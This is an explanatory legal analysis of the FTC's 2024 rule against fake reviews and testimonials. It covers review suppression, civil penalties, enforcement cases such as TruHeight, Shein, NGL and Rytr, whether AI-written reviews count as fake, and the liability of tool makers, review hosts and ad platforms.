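The rule prohibits two forms of review suppression. Nobody may try to stop or remove a review with threats, intimidation or knowingly false public accusations. And a seller may not let shoppers think that its site shows most or all of the reviews customers submitted if it has withheld some for low ratings or negative sentiment. Sellers may still sort reviews, and may withhold them for other reasons, such as obscenity or a reasonable belief that a review is fake, if they apply the same test to praise and criticism.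 A shop that deleted reviews because they looked machine-written would therefore have to delete the positive ones too. State attorneys general worried that sellers would use the permitted reasons as a pretext for withholding negative reviews, but the FTC kept its wording.

The last group covers fake indicators of social media influence. The FTC had relied on the means and instrumentalities doctrine against Devumi, but the 2024 Rule bans the sale of such indicators directly. It also bans buying them if the buyer uses them to misrepresent its influence for a commercial purpose.

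### The provision that the FTC dropped

The draft also prohibited moving reviews from one product to a "substantially different" one, as Bountiful had done with its supplements.

The FTC had trouble defining a different product. The draft excluded changes in color, size, count and flavor, and treated any other change in a material attribute as making the product substantially different. Commenters asked what would happen to a product's reviews when its maker released an updated version. Some wanted flavor off the list of harmless changes, and others wanted more attributes on it. One commenter argued that the definition raised a factual dispute, which could have required further hearings. The FTC decided it could not settle these questions on the record it had, and left the section number empty in case it returned to them.

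A company that does what Bountiful did still violates Section 5, but the FTC has to use the older, slower process to get money. People drafting an AI label face a similar problem. They have to distinguish reviews that AI wrote from reviews that AI helped write, which is at least as hard as distinguishing an old vitamin gummy from a new one.

The FTC also rejected proposals to require identity checks or proof of purchase, to ban all rewards for reviews, and to make review platforms liable for failing to remove fakes. It considered these proposals outside the scope of a rule about clearly deceptive conduct.

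### What a seller has to know

The knowledge standards in the table determine whether a business has broken the rule. To obtain a civil penalty, the FTC must also show that the business actually knew, or that objective circumstances fairly implied it knew, both that the practice was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. Refunds do not depend on this second test.

Suppose a restaurant owner pays a marketing agency for 200 reviews, and the agency has a language model write them all. The agency created and sold fake reviews, which violates the rule regardless of what it claims to have known. The owner bought them, so the FTC must show that he knew or should have known they were fake. He has no general duty to investigate reviews he pays for. But if all 200 arrive in one weekend, or several praise a dish he doesn't serve, he has the kind of warning signs that the FTC said may oblige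 a business to look further. If he ignores them, he can owe refunds. To collect a penalty as well, the FTC would have to prove the higher degree of knowledge.

The same reasoning applies to testimonials. A business that scripts a testimonial should have a reasonable basis for thinking that the script is true of the person who reads it. As an example, the FTC cited its case against Google, in which it alleged that the company had radio hosts record a standard script about a phone and refused their requests for the phone.

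Commenters objected to the "should have known" standard for opposite reasons. Amazon preferred "knew or consciously avoided" knowing. Consumer Reports wanted no knowledge requirement, because Section 5 has none. Trade groups predicted that many businesses would stop using reviews and testimonials rather than risk penalties for other people's lies. The FTC correctly replied that penalties always require a higher standard than "should have known", which addresses the worst of this fear. Businesses still risk refunds and legal fees, but the rule exempts general requests sent to all purchasers and the mere hosting of reviews, so an ordinary shop that emails its customers for feedback has little to worry about.

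For machine-written reviews, the "should have known" standard is probably most useful against businesses that buy them. A small business can order reviews in bulk, leave the writing to someone else, and avoid asking questions. Implausible speed and volume are evidence that the business should have known the reviews were fake, and language models make both more likely.

### What 1,000 fake reviews could cost

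When the FTC adopted the rule, the maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation. In April 2026, the FTC listed a maximum of $53,088 per violation for breaching an order, and in October Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) gave the same figure for breaching the rule.

If each fake review is one violation, the maximum penalty for 1,000 of them is $53,088,000 (1,000 × $53,088), but a court might count differently. When a company asked during the rulemaking whether the penalty would be about $50,000 per fake review, the FTC answered that courts would decide how to count violations. The FTC Act treats each day of a continuing failure to comply as a separate violation, which might suit suppression cases better than counting reviews. On that basis, a shop that hid bad reviews for 100 days could face a penalty of up to about $5.3 million, however many it hid.

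A court must also consider how culpable the defendant was, any earlier violations, its ability to pay, the effect on its ability to stay in business, and whatever else justice may require. Few small sellers would therefore come near the maximum. Fashion Nova's $4.2 million is about 8 percent of the $53 million figure, and Legacy Learning's $250,000 is less than half of one percent.

The gap between the maximum penalty and the likely payment matters a great deal for deterrence. If a seller expected to gain $200,000 from 1,000 fake reviews and to pay the full $53 million if caught, a 0.4 percent chance of detection would be enough to make the scheme unprofitable on average. If he expected to pay $750,000, the chance would have to be about 27 percent. A penalty per review seems well suited to software that can produce reviews endlessly, since legal exposure grows with every fake, but a court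 must also consider the seller's ability to pay, which does not grow at the same rate.

### TruHeight

The $750,000 in that example is what TruHeight agreed to pay in 2026. The company, whose legal name is Vanilla Chip, sells gummies, shakes and other supplements that it advertised as making children and teenagers taller. In April 2026 the FTC charged the company and its two founders with violating the FTC Act and the 2024 Rule.

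The FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews that its website presented as coming from customers. The company also allegedly gave buyers free or discounted products for leaving five-star reviews, on its own site and elsewhere, and used fake social media profiles run by bots to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC did not describe the software as a language model.

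The FTC did not need to address what wrote the comments, because a profile that poses as a real user is deceptive whether a person, a simple script or an advanced model writes them. A requirement to label AI text would have added one more count to the complaint but would not have helped the FTC discover the scheme.

The TruHeight settlement set a judgment of $4 million. The company and its founders had to pay $750,000 in three installments, and the FTC suspended the rest because they could not afford it. In the FTC's *TruHeight; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador described the money as consumer redress, meaning refunds, and noted that the defendants had chosen the administrative process over court. The case therefore applied the rule without testing its civil penalties. At the maximum rate, penalties for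 fifteen violations would have exceeded $750,000.

Timing may also have limited the rule's role. The rule took effect on October 21, and the FTC alleged that the fake reviews stayed up until at least November 2024. Any reviews employees wrote before October 21 predated the rule, and because the case settled, no court had to decide which reviews the rule covered.

The health claims were also a large part of the case. TruHeight had supported claims about its whole range with one flawed study, which it had sponsored and which tested a single product. Ferguson and Meador devoted most of their statement to these claims and to the danger of deceiving parents about their children's health. The settlement does not divide the $750,000 between the health claims and the fake reviews.

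The FTC later finalized the order by a vote of 2–0. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and forbids the company to misrepresent whether a reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the reviewer's experience was. The rule covers the same three misrepresentations, but the company can no longer plausibly say that it did not know about them.

### Shein and the other cases

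The largest sum came in November 2026, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million for redress. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that the FTC had accused the company of misleading shoppers about delivery times, product reviews and the origin of its cotton, and of making customer service hard to reach. Shein admitted no liability and said it still disagreed with parts of the FTC's account.

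Shein's alleged offense involving reviews was suppressing negative ones, according to *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026). Fashion Nova had settled over the same practice. An AI label would be useless against it, since the reviews that Shein allegedly hid came from unhappy customers. Shein's payment is almost twice the theoretical maximum penalty for 1,000 fake reviews, but it is a poor guide to the penalty for manipulating reviews, because the settlement gives a single figure that also covers late parcels and misdescribed cotton, whose effects on buyers are easier to trace.

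The FTC can also still ask a court to stop a business immediately, a power that *AMG Capital* did not affect. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that a federal court had temporarily halted Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sextortion, a form of blackmail in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images. Such a halt may threaten a seller with few assets more than a fine it will never pay in full.

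On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent ten warning letters to companies it suspected of violating the 2024 Rule. A letter imposes no penalty, but a company that has received one will struggle to argue later that it did not know what the rule prohibits. That knowledge is part of what the FTC has to prove to collect a penalty. The FTC's 2021 notices of penalty offenses worked similarly, but they relied on decades-old decisions, while the letters can cite a rule written for online reviews.

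States can bring their own cases or join the FTC's. Illinois joined the FTC in a May 2026 action against Premium Home Service, and Minnesota filed a parallel suit. Consumers and competitors cannot sue under the 2024 Rule, as the FTC told a commenter who assumed they could. They have to sue under other laws, such as state consumer protection statutes or, for competitors, the Lanham Act, which covers false advertising. Customers who bring a class action over fake reviews have to show how much the reviews cost them, the same difficulty that led the FTC to seek civil penalties.

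Some review platforms have stricter rules than the FTC's. Trustpilot prohibits reviews by anyone whose immediate family owns or works for the business, where the 2024 Rule would at most require a disclosure. The FTC declined to make a business's failure to monitor its endorsers a violation in itself, but said that having and following a monitoring program could affect its decision whether to bring a case.

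## When an AI-written review is fake

The 2024 Rule classifies reviews by whether a real customer had the experience described, while an "AI-generated" label depends only on how the text was written. Software can describe an experience that a customer really had, and a person can make one up, so an accurate label may not help a shopper decide whether to believe the review.

### What the rule says about AI

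Mintz's *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Generated Fake Reviews* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the rule has no requirements specific to AI. The FTC addressed AI mainly in a footnote to its explanation of the rule. It wrote that AI-generated reviews are "covered by the final rule" and that it hoped to deter the use of AI "for that illicit purpose", meaning the mass production of fakes. The footnote does not condemn software that helps real customers with their wording.

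The FTC came closest to discussing honest customers who use writing tools when it answered a comment about human helpers. The commenter worried that a business could have one person dictate a review and another write it down, then claim that the business itself had created nothing. The FTC replied that a business paying someone to transcribe "a fake or false review" is creating that review. What made it a violation was that the review was false, not that someone had transcribed it. This implies, though the FTC did not say so, that a true account does not become fake because software wrote it up. That reading fits the agency's older view that an endorser may read from a script.

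The rule is also narrower than the Endorsement Guides because it covers false accounts of a reviewer's experience, which the FTC defined as "what actually happened", but not false opinions. FTC staff later confirmed that the ban on fake reviews does not apply to someone who claims to like a product but doesn't. The Guides do require an honest opinion. So if an AI writing tool turns "it's fine" into "I adore it", the review may be deceptive under Section 5 without being fake under the rule.

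The FTC's warning letters make this distinction less clear. The *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) describes a reviewer's experience as "whether the experience was positive or negative", which could easily include an opinion. The two documents are probably compatible, because reporting a good experience after a bad one misstates what happened, while exaggerating one's enthusiasm for a decent blender does not. But writing tools tend to make changes that fall between these cases, and neither document specifies how much embellishment is too much.

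### Endorsers who only appear to be people

The FTC had already dealt with invented endorsers in July 2023, when it revised the Endorsement Guides again. The new text says that an endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". One commenter thought this wording was unclear as a reference to virtual influencers. The FTC answered that the wording also covers the writers of fake reviews and nonexistent entities that claim to endorse something. It added that fake positive reviews used to promote a product are endorsements.

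In practice, a brand cannot escape the Guides by arguing that nobody made the endorsement. The law firm Perkins Coie concludes in *FTC Finalizes Updated Guidance for Influencer and Consumer Review Programs* that brands working with virtual influencers must make sure their connection to the character is clearly disclosed. An "AI-generated" label would not disclose it, because viewers who know that the character is synthetic might still think that an independent artist created her and happened to like the product.

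The requirement of an honest opinion is harder to apply to a fictional character. Revision Legal's *Using a Virtual Influencer* says such characters cannot make claims that only a human could make, such as that a drink tastes great. That seems too strict, because what matters is what viewers believe. The Guides have never treated two women chatting about detergent in an obviously fictional scene as endorsers, and they should treat an obviously fictional cartoon enjoying a smoothie the same way. The problem arises when the character looks real and viewers think someone actually drank the smoothie.

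The 2024 Rule has a similar result, since it exempts virtual influencers unless viewers are misled into thinking that the speaker exists. A label on the character therefore has more legal effect than a label on a written review, because viewers who know that the character is synthetic have no reason to believe that it owns the product. To have this effect, the label would have to be visible in the post. InfoLawGroup's *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers* describes guidelines that require captions such as "synthetic" or "not real" in realistic videos themselves, because a note in the character's profile is not enough.

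### One blender, six messages

Suppose a shop sells a blender and publishes six messages about it. In the table, everyone who should attach an "AI-generated" label does so, and the shop knows how each message came to be written.

| Message | Under the 2023 Guides | Under the 2024 Rule | "AI-generated" label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An invented buyer's review, written by AI | Deceptive | Banned | Yes |
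| (b) A real buyer's notes, tidied by AI | Lawful | Lawful | Yes |
| (c) A real buyer's review, to which AI added praise she never gave | Deceptive | Banned if the praise misstates what happened; doubtful if it only inflates her opinion | Yes |
| (d) A review by a person paid to praise a blender he never used | Deceptive | Banned | No |
| (e) An AI avatar speaking a real customer's words | Lawful if viewers are not misled about who is speaking | Lawful | Yes |
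| (f) The shop's AI summary of all its reviews | Lawful if it reflects the reviews fairly | Probably outside the rule | Yes |

Five of the six messages would carry the label, and three of those five are lawful. The only unlabeled message, (d), is a fake written by a paid liar. A shopper who used the label to avoid fakes would trust that message and skip the one from the honest buyer in (b).

In (b), the buyer might type "strong motor, v loud, lid leaks", and the software might return "The motor is strong, but the blender is very loud and the lid leaks." The review describes a real buyer's experience with the blender. Readers learn nothing false, so the label corrects no mistake, and it might mislead them into thinking that nobody tested the blender.

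The wording of (b) matters legally in one situation. The 2023 revision made clear that an ad can claim to use an endorser's exact words by putting them in quotation marks. If the shop tidied the notes itself and quoted the result in an ad without the buyer's approval, it would depart from that guidance even though every statement was true. The same would apply if a human copywriter had tidied the notes. The shop could fix the problem by removing the quotation marks.

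Message (d) is the opposite case. Its author is human, so a rule requiring AI labels would not apply to him, and his review might look more trustworthy in a list where honest reviews carried warnings. Sunday Riley's employees wrote this kind of fake review, posing as customers, years before software could have written convincing ones.

A shop that invents a customer is unlikely to obey a labeling law, so message (a) would probably carry no label. Even with a label, the review would not be lawful. If "Dana from Ohio" praises the blender above the words "AI-generated", a reader may reasonably conclude that Dana is a real customer who used software to help with her spelling.

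Small additions by the software can turn (b) into (c). Suppose the buyer types only "good blender" and the software writes that it crushes ice in seconds and that she would buy it again. If she has never put ice in it, the first claim misstates her experience, and the second is an opinion she did not express. According to *The Growing AI Conundrum*, a commentary by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, the FTC alleged that a review generator sold by Rytr, an AI writing service, could turn little more than a product name into a detailed review unrelated to what the user had entered. The FTC has since vacated its settlement with Rytr, as DLA Piper (2025) reported, but the alleged behavior shows why "AI-assisted" is a poor category. It includes both a buyer whose software corrected her spelling and a buyer whose software made up her experience with the product.

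Message (e) depends on what viewers think the avatar represents. FTC staff have said that the rule does not generally ban AI "stock avatars", the ready-made synthetic presenters that advertisers can hire, and that it bans an avatar's testimonial only if the underlying testimonial is fake. The ad may still be deceptive under Section 5 if viewers think they are watching the actual customer. The Guides have long addressed the same problem with actors. New York now has its own law on synthetic performers.

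The avatar's appearance can also mislead. The 2023 Guides say that an ad must not pair an endorser's words with someone else's image if the image misrepresents a characteristic that matters to buyers. In one FTC example, a customer truthfully says that she lost 50 pounds, but the "after" picture shows someone who seems to weigh 100 pounds, although the customer still weighed 250. The picture suggests that she lost a third of her weight (50 pounds out of 150) instead of a sixth (50 out of 300). An avatar is more likely to mislead in this way in an ad for a diet or an acne cream than in one for a blender, and an "AI-generated" label would not show viewers what the real customer looked like.

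The label also would not show whether a person had agreed to the use of their likeness. FTC staff say that using a celebrity avatar without permission to praise a product violates the rule if reasonable consumers would think the celebrity had really given the testimonial. Mark Cuban, an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, told the FTC that he had received more than 100 emails from people who bought fake products because of misused images of him and the show's other investors.

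The AI summary in (f) does not fit the rule well. A consumer review is an evaluation that a consumer, or someone posing as one, submits, and nobody submitted the summary. The exemption for websites that merely host reviews does not clearly apply either, because it covers displaying what consumers wrote, and the summary is the shop's own statement. If a third of buyers complain about the leaking lid and the summary does not mention it, the ban on suppression probably does not apply, since the complaints are still on the page. FTC staff say that even listing all the five-star reviews first is not suppression under the rule. But the 2023 Guides warn against organizing or editing reviews in a way that misrepresents what consumers think, so the shop could still be liable under Section 5. A label saying that a machine wrote the summary would not tell shoppers whether it matches the reviews, which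 matters more.

A text label also can't be applied to a review that is only a star rating, and a bot can leave thousands of those. The FTC addressed a similar problem with incentives in 2023. It said that disclosing an incentive in each review may not be enough if those reviews materially raise a product's average rating, and that the seller would then probably need another disclosure next to the average. Labeling every AI-written review would likewise leave the average without a disclosure.

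### Machine-made followers, messages and survey respondents

The 2024 Rule also covers indicators of social media influence, which are figures the public uses to judge how influential someone is, such as counts of followers, likes, shares and comments. They are fake if they do not reflect a real person's or organization's activities, opinions, findings or experiences, and the definition expressly includes indicators generated by bots. As with reviews, the FTC focused on whether an indicator reflected something real rather than on the technology that produced it. A real follower who uses AI to write her comment is therefore not a fake follower.

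This part of the rule does not cover a person who buys followers out of vanity. The definition also leaves out signals that only a platform's ranking software can see, although faking them can push a product in front of more shoppers. The violation is using a bot account to inflate someone's influence, such as by following or watching them, not creating the account.

Comments can fall under more than one part of the rule. The number of comments on a post is an indicator of influence, and a comment that praises the product may be a fake testimonial if the seller arranged it. The bot profiles that TruHeight allegedly used on its Facebook and Instagram pages fit both descriptions.

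Private messages differ from reviews, as the NGL Labs case shows. NGL ran an app that let teenagers invite anonymous messages from friends. According to the FTC, the company began sending users computer-generated messages in 2022 that seemed to come from real people, such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did." The app then advertised a paid service, NGL Pro, that would supposedly reveal the sender. KTVZ's *Popular app banned from hosting young teens in a groundbreaking settlement* reported that the complaint accused NGL of creating more than 1,000 such messages and sending them millions of times. Users who paid as much as $9.99 a week got only hints, such as a rough location or a type of phone.

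The messages were fake user activity that made people buy something, but they were not reviews or testimonials because they were not about a product. They were not indicators of influence either, because only the recipient saw them. The rule would probably not have covered them even if it had been in force when the FTC brought the case in July 2024. The agency relied on Section 5 for the messages, and the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) also placed them under that section.

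NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop marketing anonymous messaging apps to children and teenagers, according to the FTC's *Anonymous messaging app targeting teens* (2024). The settlement does not prove that Section 5 alone is enough for fake messages, because the complaint also relied on a children's privacy law, a California statute and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers subscriptions, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Bans Anonymous Messaging App from Offering App to Kids Under 18*. The FTC can seek refunds for violations of the subscription law in a single lawsuit, just as it can for violations of its rules. To get refunds from a company that sent fake messages without breaking any of these other laws, the FTC would have to use the slower process that remains after *AMG Capital*.

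A label would have been more useful here than on a review. A user who saw "automated message" above "I know what you did" would have had little reason to pay for the sender's name. NGL would never have added the label voluntarily, because users paid in the false belief that a person had sent the message.

The rule covers only some uses of simulated survey respondents. Suppose the blender's maker asks a language model to play 1,000 customers and then advertises that "87 percent of users prefer it". This looks like an endorsement under the 2023 Guides, because the endorser may appear to be a group. The rule defines a testimonial more narrowly, as a message that seems to reflect the experience of "a consumer", and the FTC explained that by an individual it meant a single human being. The percentage therefore probably falls outside the rule and under Section 5, where the claim that real users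 answered would be false and clearly material. If the ad instead quoted one simulated respondent by name, it would contain a fake testimonial and the rule would apply.

The maker could lawfully use the same simulation to choose a color for the lid, because that would deceive nobody. It could also advertise the result if it said plainly that software had simulated the customers, although few shoppers would then care about the 87 percent. A label reading "AI-generated" beneath the chart would not be plain enough, because readers might think it meant that AI had drawn the chart.

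### Whether to label all AI text anyway

A requirement to label all AI text has two advantages. It is easy to state, and it does not depend on proof of what the reviewer experienced. To show that a review is fake, an investigator may have to find an anonymous buyer or establish that she never existed, while the seller insists that she is a satisfied customer who wants privacy. Under a labeling requirement, the investigator would only have to prove that software wrote the unlabeled text.

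The label could also work as a warning sign if honest customers rarely used AI. Truth in Advertising made a similar argument about Rytr, writing that consumers have "no economic incentive" to buy a tool for writing their own honest reviews. This is sensible for a paid review generator, which is mostly worth its price to someone who needs many reviews. It is much weaker for general assistants, which many people already use to write emails and can use for a review at no extra cost. The more customers write reviews this way, the less an "AI-generated" label helps readers judge whether a review is honest.

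The second advantage may also be smaller than it seems. A shop can check its order records to see whether a reviewer bought the product, but not whether she wrote the review herself. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether using a grammar checker, a translation or a suggested sentence triggers the label. A strict rule would put a warning on reviews by honest people who have difficulty writing or who write in a second language, while a loose one would let a seller avoid the label by claiming that a person wrote the first draft.

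The most serious legal objection comes from the FTC's own reasoning. During the 2023 revision, one commenter wanted the agency to require disclosure of every connection between endorser and seller. The FTC replied that it could not do so under Section 5, because an audience that expects a connection is not deceived when nobody mentions it. It added that finding out what audiences expect might require testing.

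For AI, that would mean testing whether a significant minority of readers assume that customers write their reviews unaided, and whether it matters to them. Even if both are true today, the argument for a label under Section 5 would weaken if more readers came to expect AI wording. The argument is much stronger for a synthetic face that viewers take for a customer's, or for a simulated panel presented as a survey, because the audience believes in people who do not exist.

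## Who answers for a fake review

The FTC cannot pursue a reviewer who does not exist, so it has to hold someone else responsible. In 2009 the obvious candidate was the seller who paid for the endorsement.

### The seller as sponsor

The 2009 Guides treat an endorsement as something a seller sponsors. In one of the FTC's examples, a skin-care company asks a blogger to try a new body lotion. The company has never claimed that the lotion treats any disease, and the blogger doesn't ask whether it does, but she writes that it cures eczema and recommends it to readers who have the condition. Both she and the company are liable for the unsupported claim. The FTC advised sellers to monitor their endorsers to limit this risk.

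This arrangement is reasonable because the company chose the blogger, profits from her post and can stop paying her. Once a company was under an order, the FTC could make the advice mandatory, as it did with Legacy Learning's monthly checks. The FTC applied similar reasoning to intermediaries in its 2023 revision of the Guides, under which advertising agencies, public relations firms, review brokers and reputation managers may be liable for endorsements they know or should know are deceptive.

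A seller who uses a language model to invent customers doesn't need a blogger or a broker. The legal case against him is simpler because he produced the fake reviews himself and cannot blame an endorser who went too far. He also has no endorsers to monitor and leaves few traces for an investigator to follow. The company whose software wrote the text and the site that published it are usually much easier to locate than the seller. The FTC acted against a software company in 2024 and reversed itself about fifteen months later.

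### The case against Rytr

Rytr sells a writing assistant that drafts text for subscribers, who choose a "use case" such as an email, a blog post or a product description. In September 2024 the FTC filed a complaint over a use case called "Testimonial & Review" as part of Operation AI Comply, a sweep against deceptive uses of AI. One sample in the complaint praised a roofing company in the voice of a longtime client who had tried many other roofers and found the staff very friendly.

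Subscribers on the unlimited plan could use the feature to generate as many reviews as they liked. In its complaint, the FTC counted 630 subscribers who had each generated more than 100 reviews, 114 who had generated more than 1,000, and 24 who had generated more than 10,000. Those 24 alone produced over 240,000 reviews.

The FTC accused Rytr of violating Section 5 in two ways. It alleged that Rytr gave subscribers the means and instrumentalities to deceive, because the software added specific details that users had not supplied and that would almost certainly be false if they posted them. It also alleged that offering the service was unfair, because the service was likely to harm consumers and had little or no legitimate use. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) points out that the FTC did not allege that the reviews had deceived anyone, that anybody had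 published one, or that any user had posted Rytr's text without revising it.

Rytr settled, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials* describes an order that barred the company from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews and required twenty years of compliance reporting. The order still allowed Rytr to sell a general writing assistant, and a subscriber could presumably have asked that assistant, or any rival chatbot, for the same review.

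The commissioners had voted 3–2 to bring the case, with Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson against. According to the National Law Review, they objected that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted Rytr's reviews online, and that the majority had ignored the tool's benefits, such as suggesting ideas the user would not have thought of. They also noted that a customer could use it to draft a truthful review of her own experience. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since someone might use any of them to write a false advertisement.

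The consumer groups Consumer Reports and Truth in Advertising supported the case. Consumer Reports (2024) told the FTC that Rytr had designed the feature to create unlimited reviews from limited input. It blamed the persistence of fake reviews on a lack of consequences, including for platforms that tolerate them. The FTC made the order final in December 2024, with Holyoak and Ferguson dissenting again.

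In July 2025, when Ferguson was chairman of the FTC, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, modify or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the FTC set aside the entire Rytr order on December 22, 2025, with the company's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action under the plan. The same day, the FTC sent its ten warning letters under the 2024 Rule. Together, the two actions put responsibility on businesses that use fake reviews and largely took it off the companies whose software can write them.

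### When a tool maker is still liable

The reversal did not abolish means-and-instrumentalities liability. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* names three situations in which courts and the agency have accepted it, and says there are "at least" three. For each situation, the table gives the FTC's reason for finding it absent in Rytr's case and a hypothetical that would probably qualify.

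| Situation | Why the FTC found it absent | A case that would probably qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers | The complaint alleged only that customers might use the tool to make such material | An agency has a language model write 200 reviews by invented buyers and sells them to a restaurant |
| The product or service is inherently deceptive | The complaint itself described an honest use, producing a first draft that the user can edit | A program creates fake customer accounts and posts ratings from them |
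| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5 | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of unlawful use, or that anyone had published the reviews | A writing service keeps working for a client who has explained that the customers are invented |

The FTC's reasoning is persuasive on the first two situations, because Rytr did not supply finished advertisements and its tool could help an honest customer. The question of Rytr's knowledge is closer. A subscriber who generates 10,000 reviews in a year averages 27 a day, and nobody has that many purchases to describe. A marketing agency might have an innocent explanation, but Rytr's records gave it good reason to ask for one.

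The FTC answered that the complaint never connected those numbers to published reviews. That objection is fair, since an unpublished review deceives nobody, but it applies more to the 2024 investigation than to the theory behind the complaint. A complaint could meet the standard the FTC set out in 2025 if it traced one heavy user's reviews to a shop's product page and showed that Rytr had ignored the warning signs.

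The FTC also rejected the unfairness claim. A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC concluded that the complaint had not adequately alleged any likely injury. It also found that the complaint contradicted itself by claiming the tool had little or no legitimate use while describing it as producing detailed, genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort.

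That last argument is weak. A detailed review that takes little effort helps an honest customer only if the details are true, and the original complaint was that the software made them up. The opposing view, that few people need a dedicated tool to write their own honest reviews, is plausible for subscribers who generated thousands of reviews. But the FTC had no evidence of how many others used the tool for a first draft and then corrected it, and it needed that evidence to justify banning the whole service.

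The 2024 Rule took effect about four weeks after the FTC announced the Rytr case, so the complaint relied on Section 5 alone. The rule's ban on creating or selling fake reviews states no knowledge requirement, and a future commission might apply it to a review generator. The tool's maker would reply that it sells drafts, which become reviews only when customers submit them. The current FTC seems unlikely to bring such a case. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytrs Block* concludes that the agency now largely rejects holding neutral tool providers liable for what their customers do.

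Commissioners of both parties have been wary of holding suppliers liable without proof of knowledge. In early 2024, under a Democratic chair, the FTC adopted a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies but left out a clause on supplying the "means and instrumentalities" for impersonation. According to Legal Dive, the FTC explained that some commenters feared strict liability for "innocent and unwitting" suppliers. The FTC then asked the public whether companies, including AI platforms, should be liable if they know or have reason to know that customers use their products for impersonation.

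The Rytr case shows that Section 5 gives the FTC little basis for requiring every AI company to label the reviews its software writes. A tool with honest uses is not itself deceptive, and an unlabeled draft does not show that the company behind the tool knew of a fraud. A legislature could still require toolmakers to label these reviews.

### Sites that publish other people's reviews

The review host is the other party that is easy to find. The FTC's 2024 Rule defines hosting, roughly, as providing the technical means for people to see or hear reviews that consumers have submitted. A business that only hosts reviews does not violate the bans on buying fake reviews and spreading fake testimonials. The exemption does not cover reviews the host fabricates, so a new review site that filled its pages with reviews from invented customers would be creating fake reviews.

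Even without the exemption, hosts would have a strong defense. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This blocks many civil claims over users' posts, even when the service knows that a post is false. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a judgment that a former client's Yelp reviews were defamatory and an order requiring Yelp to remove them. The California Supreme Court ruled that Section 230 protected Yelp from the order.

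Section 230 does not protect a host's own statements, which is why the FTC could bring a case against Sitejabber, a review platform, in November 2024. Sitejabber collected ratings for businesses that paid for its services. According to the FTC, it asked shoppers for a rating at the moment of purchase, before they had received anything, and then included those ratings in its published averages and review counts as if they came from people who had experienced the product or service. Even if the shoppers all answered honestly about the checkout page, Sitejabber's own presentation of their ratings was deceptive.

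The settlement barred Sitejabber from making such misrepresentations and from giving others the means to make them. It is a useful precedent for authenticity labels that tell readers a review comes from a confirmed customer. The FTC held Sitejabber to its claim about its reviewers, though it did not require the company to vouch for them. The same reasoning would apply to a "human-written" badge if the host had no sound way of knowing whether it was true. It might also apply to a host's AI summary of its reviews, because the summary is the host's own statement.

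Companies that organize other people's deceptive advertising can also lose Section 230 protection. LeadClick Media managed a network of marketers who promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites that included comments from invented customers. In 2016 a federal appeals court held LeadClick liable because it knew of the deception, had the authority to control it and took part in it. LeadClick was paid for this work and dealt directly with the marketers, which makes it more like a sponsor than a site where strangers post reviews.

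### The FTC's 2026 question about advertising platforms

The FTC has begun to ask more of platforms, though not about reviews. In August 2026 Ferguson warned that social media companies could face lawsuits and civil penalties for "burying their head in the sand" about fraudulent advertisers (Miller, 2026, *US FTC chair warns social media companies over scam ads*). On September 24 the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on whether to update its impersonation rule to address platforms' role in promoting scams.

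The existing rule covers only the impostors. The notice, published on October 1, concerns whether search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces should face their own rules when impostors use them to reach victims. It focuses on ad optimization, the software platforms use to decide who sees an ad. Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* quotes the FTC's complaint that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". This resembles the 2009 sponsor argument, with the platform in the seller's place, because the platform takes money for the message and can decline to run it.

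The request is at an early stage, and the FTC has not proposed binding text. The request concerns scammers who impersonate a government agency or a business. An invented customer who praises a blender impersonates neither, so a rule on this subject would not cover fake reviews, even on the same marketplaces. It would also not cover most sites that publish reviews without selling advertising for the products. A House bill from February 2026, the *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act* (2026), is similarly limited to commercial advertisements.

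Google's policy is to automatically add the label "Not a government website" to passport-service ads from companies that are not certified government providers. In a comment to the FTC, the advocacy group Truth in Advertising reported that when it searched for "passport application" and "passport renewal", the top sponsored result both times was an unlabeled ad from Gov+, a private company, although some competitors' ads had the label. The group also saw the labels change from day to day. These few searches don't establish an error rate, but they illustrate a risk for any label that a platform applies inconsistently. Readers who have learned to look for the label may trust an ad without it.

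TechFreedom, a think tank, argues that the FTC's approach depends on a mistaken reading of Section 230. According to its *FTC's Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230*, the FTC's position is that the law protects only passive hosting, not platforms that recommend or promote other people's content. The group says all but one of the federal appeals court decisions on the question conflict with that position. The exception is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech.

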